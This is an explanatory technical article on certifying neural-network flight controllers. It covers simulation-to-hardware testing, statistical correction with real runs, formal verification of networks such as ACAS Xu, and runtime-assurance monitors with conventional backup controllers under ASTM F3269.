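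Developers can also vary the simulator during training, as in the earlier example of the car's brakes. This is called domain randomisation. For every flight, the altitude-hold team could draw a new engine delay between 0 and 8 seconds, a new aircraft weight and a new altimeter lag. Rapid reversals would then score badly on most flights, and the network would learn gentler control.

With randomisation, the team has to show that real engines lie within the range used in training, which is easier than showing that the simulated engine matches the real one. If the team measures 59 engines chosen at random and all of them fall within the range, it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of engines do.

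Training a network across a range does not show how well it performs in every part of that range. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a paper on robot arms, makes this point and proposes mapping the boundary between success and failure across quantities such as friction and mass. For the altitude hold, the map might show that the network works for engine delays of up to 6 seconds with a light aircraft but only up to 4 seconds with a heavy one. An engineer can check such a map against real engines and include it in the declared operating conditions.

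The real tests that follow usually come in stages, so that an early surprise does little damage. The team first runs the network on the actual flight computer, connected to a simulated aircraft. It then flies the real aircraft at high altitude in calm air, with a pilot ready to take over, before moving to lower altitudes and worse weather. Each stage tests part of the gap between simulation and reality, from the flight computer to the atmosphere.

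### Learned controllers that reached hardware

Several learned controllers have moved successfully from simulation to hardware. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that Swift, a racing drone trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, had beaten three human champions. Swift won 15 of 25 races, each lasting about 20 seconds. Before the races, the team had corrected the simulator using about a minute of recorded real flight and then continued the training. Collisions caused several of Swift's ten losses.

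The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to fly under experimental software. From December 2022 it flew with learned controllers trained in simulation, and in September 2023 it fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced the results in April 2024. The X-62A had made 21 test flights with safety pilots aboard, who didn't have to take over during the dogfights. The teams made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the course of these flights. This is a sensible way to develop a controller, but it means the 21 flights tested a series of different versions.

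Liu and colleagues ran the most recent hardware tests on the University of Michigan's track. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5, a learned system not trained only in simulation, faced a dummy car turning across its path and a dummy child crossing the road. It passed all ten test cases. The researchers also put Autoware in a real Lincoln and surrounded it with virtual traffic. The Lincoln crashed in several ways, much as it had in the simulator, and in one lap it braked too late for a car running a red light. Because the researchers gave Autoware the exact position of every other vehicle, as they had in the simulation, the agreement covers the car's decisions and movements but not its cameras.

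| System | Real trials | Upper limit if every trial had been clean and on one version |
|---|---|---|
| Swift | 25 races | 11% of races |
| X-62A | 21 flights | 13% of flights |
| Tesla | 10 track cases | 26% of cases |

The projects set out to show that a learned controller can work on real hardware, and they did, so these numbers are not a criticism of them. One good flight is enough to show that a controller can work, but it takes vastly more flights to show how rarely it fails.

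A run of successful projects also gives only limited assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts with no knowledge of a method and sees it succeed in all n attempts should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). If ten learned controllers have all moved safely from simulation to hardware, the probability for the eleventh is about 92%. The formula assumes that the eleventh is much like the others, so it wouldn't apply if the first ten flew racing drones and the eleventh held a passenger aircraft's altitude.

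### Combining a few real runs with many simulated ones

Some statistical methods use a small number of real runs to correct a large number of simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) presents one called SureSim, for learned controllers of robot arms. The team runs the controller in many simulated situations. It then takes a few situations, runs each both in reality and in the simulator, and uses the average difference as a correction:

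estimate = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated tasks. In 50 tasks run both in the simulator and in reality, it succeeds 44 times in the simulator and 38 times in reality, a difference of 12 percentage points. Subtracting this difference from 90% gives a corrected estimate of 78%.

The 50 real runs alone would have given 76%, so the simulator's benefit is a more precise estimate. If the two results disagree in 8 of the 50 pairs, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 5.5 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the real runs alone. Without the simulator, the team would need about 61 real runs to match that precision, so it has saved 18% of the real runs. SureSim's developers report similar savings of 20% to 25% or more in tests with two kinds of learned controller. A better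 simulator would save more, because the pairs would disagree less often.

The method doesn't require an accurate simulator. If the simulator is poor, the correction becomes noisy and the team gains little, but the estimate stays valid. The method also addresses the problem of training and testing a controller in the same simulator, because the real runs expose any reliance by the controller on the simulator's errors.

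The method still assumes that the team chooses the paired tasks at random from the conditions the robot will meet in service, that the simulated task in each pair reproduces the real one, and that the controller stays the same throughout.

The remaining limit is that failures can be rare. If a robot arm drops a quarter of its objects, a few dozen runs are enough to reveal the difference between simulation and reality. The altitude hold might fly 1,000 paired flights without failing in the simulator or the air. The correction would then be zero, but the team could conclude only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 real flights fail in a way the simulator doesn't show.

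## Proof against a complete reference, and runtime limits

An applicant who can't test a network for three billion hours can try to rely less on testing. One way is to prove mathematically that the network meets a requirement for every input. Another is to accept that the network will sometimes fail and have simpler software take over before the failure does harm.

### What DO-333 accepts

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets an applicant replace some reviews and tests with mathematical analysis. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes it as making certification by such methods possible, with an emphasis on sound ones. A sound method never reports that a property holds when it doesn't, though it may fail to reach an answer. Simulation testing is not sound, because even a million well-chosen flights without a failure don't rule out a failure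 in an untested case.

Authorities accept proofs about ordinary code. Airbus replaced some unit tests of the A380's software with proofs before DO-333 existed. The applicant has to state each property in exact notation and still has to test the program on the target computer.

Structural coverage measures tests, so it is not useful for a component that the team verifies by proof alone. DO-333 instead requires, among other things, evidence that the set of requirements is complete. The altitude-hold network would not meet this condition because its team wrote only two firm high-level requirements.

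### How a verifier bounds a network

A test runs one input through the network, while a verifier takes a whole region of inputs and calculates limits that the output cannot cross for any input in that region.

Suppose a network has one input x, the altitude error in hundreds of feet, which lies between −1 and 1. One hidden ReLU unit receives x, another receives −x, and the network's output is their sum. The output is therefore the absolute value of the error, so its true maximum is 1. The requirement is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

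- Interval bounds: each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is above 1.5, the verifier has no answer. The bound is loose because it allows both units to be 1 at once, which can't happen.
- Linear bounds: in this region the first unit never exceeds (x + 1) ÷ 2, and the second never exceeds (1 − x) ÷ 2. When the verifier adds them, x cancels and leaves exactly 1, which proves the requirement.
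- Splitting: if x is positive, the second unit is off and the output is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit is off and the output is again at most 1. This also proves the requirement.

Modern verifiers combine linear bounds with splitting. Bounds alone can leave a question open, but a verifier that keeps splitting will eventually find either a proof or a counterexample, an input that breaks the requirement (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). This can take a long time. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

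### Proving what the altitude hold's team wrote down

The altitude-hold network has five inputs and 128 hidden units, which is small for a verifier. Its override requirement is an output of zero, but a trained network will almost never produce exactly zero across a whole region. The team would have to allow a tolerance, say 10 feet per minute, and get the safety engineers to accept it.

The verifier then needs four regions, one for each combination of the ground-proximity and gear signals. In each, the override is on and both altitudes range from 0 to 50,000 feet. Together the regions contain the 10 billion whole-foot cases and all the fractional altitudes between them. If the network commands a climb of 300 feet per minute when the altitude error is large, as in the earlier example, the verifier finds altitudes at which that happens, even if the team never thought to test large errors.

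Stability is harder to state. Gariel and colleagues note that early proofs concerned local robustness, meaning that the output doesn't change under small disturbances of one chosen input. A certifiable system needs the same guarantee around every input. To check this for 20 feet of altimeter noise, the verifier has to compare two runs of the same network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard language for writing properties could not express this comparison until a new version in 2026.

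Proof still cannot catch the flickering ground-proximity signal, because the team has no property to prove. Brat's NASA slides, *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, describe a tool called Prophecy that infers likely if-then rules from a trained network and then tries to prove them. These rules could give the safety engineers part of the missing list of derived requirements, but the engineers would still have to judge every rule, and the list would contain only the patterns the tool had found.

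### Collision avoidance and its table

The best-known proofs about networks concern ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers calculated a score for every possible advisory in every situation, and the system issues the advisory with the best score. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw scores take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a horizontal table reduced by a factor of about 180 exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

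Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the scores. Each has five inputs, 300 hidden units and about 13,000 parameters. Reluplex, a verifier from 2017, checked ten properties of these early networks. One property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

These properties are now a standard test for verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 186 problems, covering four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, three tools solved all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47.

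When a network is trained to copy a complete table, an engineer can easily investigate a counterexample by looking up the same encounter in the table. If the table gives the same advisory, the property was probably too strict. Otherwise, the network has copied the table incorrectly.

A network could satisfy all ten properties and still give bad advice, because the properties cover only a small part of what it does. But the table contains the right answer for every situation, so the team can require the network to agree with it everywhere.

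### Storing the network's mistakes

A 2021 hybrid design described by Christensen and colleagues does this by keeping part of the table. Its developers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network's possible advisories in each box were consistent with the table. Where they could not confirm this, they stored the table's entries. On board, the system checks the stored entries first and runs the network only if it finds nothing there. The study covered one time to closest approach and one fixed speed for each aircraft.

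Christensen and colleagues built hybrids for two simplified, open-source systems based on ACAS X, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every point of the table's grid instead of using the verifier.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
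| Size of networks and stored mistakes | 5 MB | 234 MB |

The combined system gives the table's answer at every grid point, however poor the networks are, because a worse network only requires more stored entries. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets EASA's objective for a generalisation bound, with a gap of exactly zero. It also meets the objectives for requirements-based verification of the trained and onboard models. They trained and tested on the same data, which would normally invalidate the test but is reasonable here because the data contain every input the network will ever receive.

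The drawback of this guarantee is that the system rounds each real situation to the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate between scores. The 2021 design uses boxes that cover the continuous space.

The memory savings are also less impressive than they look. If the system only needs the best advisory at the nearest grid point, a list with one byte per point would take 2.2 and 36.5 megabytes, less than the hybrids use. The case for compression therefore depends on the full-size tables, which have far more points, and nobody knows yet how large a hybrid for those would be. The certification argument still holds because it doesn't depend on size.

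### Why few controllers have such a reference

With a complete reference, a reviewer can look up what even an opaque network should do in every case.

Surrogate networks imitate a slower model. Some learn from a model predictive controller, which plans several seconds ahead at every step. Engineers can run the slow controller on any input to get the correct output, but they can't run it on infinitely many inputs.

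Neither the altitude hold trained on scores nor a network that finds pedestrians in camera images has such a reference. Developers often choose learning because no reference exists, so the approach that works best for ACAS Xu cannot be used for most of the controllers that need it.

The reference can also be wrong, since the ACAS X scores come from a model of how aircraft and pilots behave.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

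The annual competition gives the best picture of current limits. The tool α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2026. These are its results on some of the 2025 problems:

| Problem | Parameters in the network | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of a mechanical part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |
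| Classifiers with 100 kinds of image | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Factors other than size also matter. In the VGG16 problems, the verifier checks whether changing the pixels of one image can alter the answer, which covers only a tiny region of all possible images. The transformers are 2,000 times smaller but use more complicated functions, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, had already removed those that a quick method could settle. Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone, before the verifier has stored any bounds.

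The mechanical-part problem is the closest to certification. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, supplied the networks, which use sensor readings to estimate how long a part will last. Its engineers could state useful properties without a complete reference. For instance, the estimate must move in the expected direction as readings change, and must fall in a given range for given readings. The tools proved 39 of the 62 properties and found counterexamples to the other 23. EASA took part in this work and published a joint report with Collins in 2023 on formal methods for learning assurance.

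Verifiers make mistakes. In 2025, one set of 50 problems had a counterexample hidden in each, yet the tools NeuralSAT and CORA reported 12 and 18 of them, respectively, as proved. The organisers counted these answers as wrong only when they allowed for a rounding error of one part in a million. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while processors round. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for checking counterexamples in 2026 but acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how a particular machine does the arithmetic.

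An applicant can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit than the requirement sets. For the override, the team could prove that the network's output stays within 9 feet per minute of zero and show that the onboard code's output differs from the network's by less than 1 foot per minute.

Trusting the verifier is harder. A team that drops tests because of a verifier's result falls under criterion 2 of the tool rules, which at level A means TQL-4. The leading tools are research software that changes every year, so qualifying one would take a lot of work. It would be easier if the verifier wrote out its proof and a small, simple program checked it, because the applicant would then qualify only the checker. Kaulen and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

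### Proofs that include the aircraft

A proof about the network alone can show that its command stays under a cap. Whether the aircraft stays within 100 feet of its target altitude also depends on the engines, wings and air. To prove that it does, the verifier has to follow the network and a model of the aircraft together, step by step, for a whole range of starting conditions.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools attempting 12 such problems. In one, a car brakes suddenly, and the tool must show that the network-controlled car behind it keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The controlling network has five layers of 20 units. Another problem uses nine networks of about the same size to advise a pilot to climb or descend, and assumes both aircraft keep a constant horizontal speed.

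Such a proof covers only the model. If the model's engines responded instantly, the altitude-hold network that keeps reversing its command would pass. Proving the property for every engine delay between 0 and 8 seconds would be a much stronger result than simulating a sample of delays, but the model would still need the same credibility assessment as a simulator.

### A monitor with a backup

Runtime assurance leaves the network unproven and limits what it can do. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets out how to build such a system. ASTM is an American standards body, and its committee wrote the standard for uncrewed aircraft, though it may apply to parts of crewed ones. The network, or any other function without the usual development evidence, sits among four trusted parts:

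- The input manager checks the sensor data.
- The safety monitor watches the aircraft, the network's output or both.
- The recovery function is a backup that can keep the aircraft safe.
- The switch passes on either the network's command or the backup's.

A few lines of ordinary code after the network can meet some of the altitude hold's requirements by capping the command at 1,000 feet per minute and replacing it with zero while the override is on. The monitor is for dangers that develop over time.

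Suppose that in cruise the aircraft must never sink more than 300 feet below its selected altitude, because another aircraft may be flying 1,000 feet lower. The backup is a simple conventional controller that levels the aircraft off. It needs 2 seconds to take effect and then slows the descent by 3 feet per second every second. The aircraft keeps sinking in the meantime:

height lost = descent rate × delay + descent rate² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

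The monitor must switch when the distance already lost plus this further loss reaches 300 feet.

| Descent rate | Further height lost | Switch when the aircraft is this far below |
|---|---|---|
| 500 feet per minute | 28 feet | 272 feet |
| 1,000 feet per minute | 80 feet | 220 feet |
| 2,000 feet per minute, in a downdraught | 252 feet | 48 feet |

F3269 separates the limit that the aircraft must never cross from the earlier threshold that triggers the switch, because a monitor that switched only at the limit would always be too late.

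### What moves from the network to the monitor

ASTM requires the trusted parts to meet the assurance level set by the safety assessment, which is level A for the altitude hold. Tracing, derived requirements and MC/DC then apply to the monitor, switch, input manager and backup. All four are conventional programs that a reviewer can read, and the monitor's main rule is one formula and one comparison.

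The network no longer has to produce that evidence, and it needs less testing because it only has to work well enough that the backup rarely takes over. About 3,000 flight hours without a switch to the backup would support a claim of fewer than one switch per thousand hours, which is feasible in a test programme. Retraining becomes easier too, since F3269 is intended to let developers upgrade the unproven function with few changes to the approval.

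The monitor also catches behaviour that nobody foresaw. If a flickering ground-proximity signal makes the network dive, the monitor reacts to the dive, even if no requirement mentions flickering signals. Unlike a comparison between two dissimilar networks, it doesn't need a correct command to compare against. For an opaque controller with an incomplete specification, this is much more useful than proving two or three known requirements.

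### Where a monitor falls short

The monitor needs a limit it can measure. A network that climbs too gently above 35,000 feet never crosses the 300-foot bound, so someone would also have to think of a limit on climbing time. Perception is harder to monitor, because if a car's camera network misses a child behind a parked van, the monitor can respond only if another sensor has detected the child.

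The monitor also depends on its inputs, so a faulty altimeter that misleads the network may mislead the monitor in the same way. The input manager can compare measurements with known behaviour and reject a reading that jumps by 2,000 feet in a second, but a slow drift would be harder to detect.

The backup has to work from every state in which the monitor may hand over. If the network has let the aircraft slow almost to a stall, a backup that levels off by raising the nose could cause the stall. Under F3269, the system covers only those conditions in which the monitor can detect the problem and the backup can recover from it. The team would have to add a minimum speed to the monitor's checks or design a better backup. Proof is useful here because a simple backup is much easier than a network to verify from all its starting states.

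A tight limit causes false alarms. If the bound were 100 feet, turbulence that left the aircraft 75 feet low and sinking at 500 feet per minute would trigger the switch even if the network was already correcting the error, because 75 plus 28 is more than 100. Frequent switching would annoy a crew and leave the network disconnected much of the time. The monitor may return control once the network behaves acceptably, but it should wait for a comfortable margin, or control could switch back and forth.

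An aircraft with a trustworthy backup may still need a network because the backup can be crude. It may burn more fuel or give a rougher ride, which is acceptable for a few minutes. Runtime assurance is of little help where no safe crude option exists, as in the last seconds of a camera-guided landing.

### Uses and regulators' responses

The most successful example overrides a human pilot rather than a network. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which predicts the aircraft's path and pulls up if the plane is about to hit the ground. The system has saved pilots who lost consciousness. F3269's worked examples include ground collision avoidance, a machine learning autopilot, and a neural network that adapts a drone's flight control.

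Civil regulators have shown interest but have not committed. F3269 states that no accepted guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions existed when ASTM wrote it. A paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the reasoning behind the standard's revision has an FAA co-author, as well as co-authors from Boeing and the German Aerospace Center. This shows that the FAA followed the work, but it isn't an approval. EASA's concept papers include safety risk mitigation for cases where, as Brat's slides put it, nobody can open the "AI black box" far enough.

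No civil authority has publicly approved a learned flight controller at level A on the basis that a monitor protects it. An applicant seeking the first such approval would have to agree with the authority, for its particular system, on the limits, the backup controller and the acceptable rate of switching.
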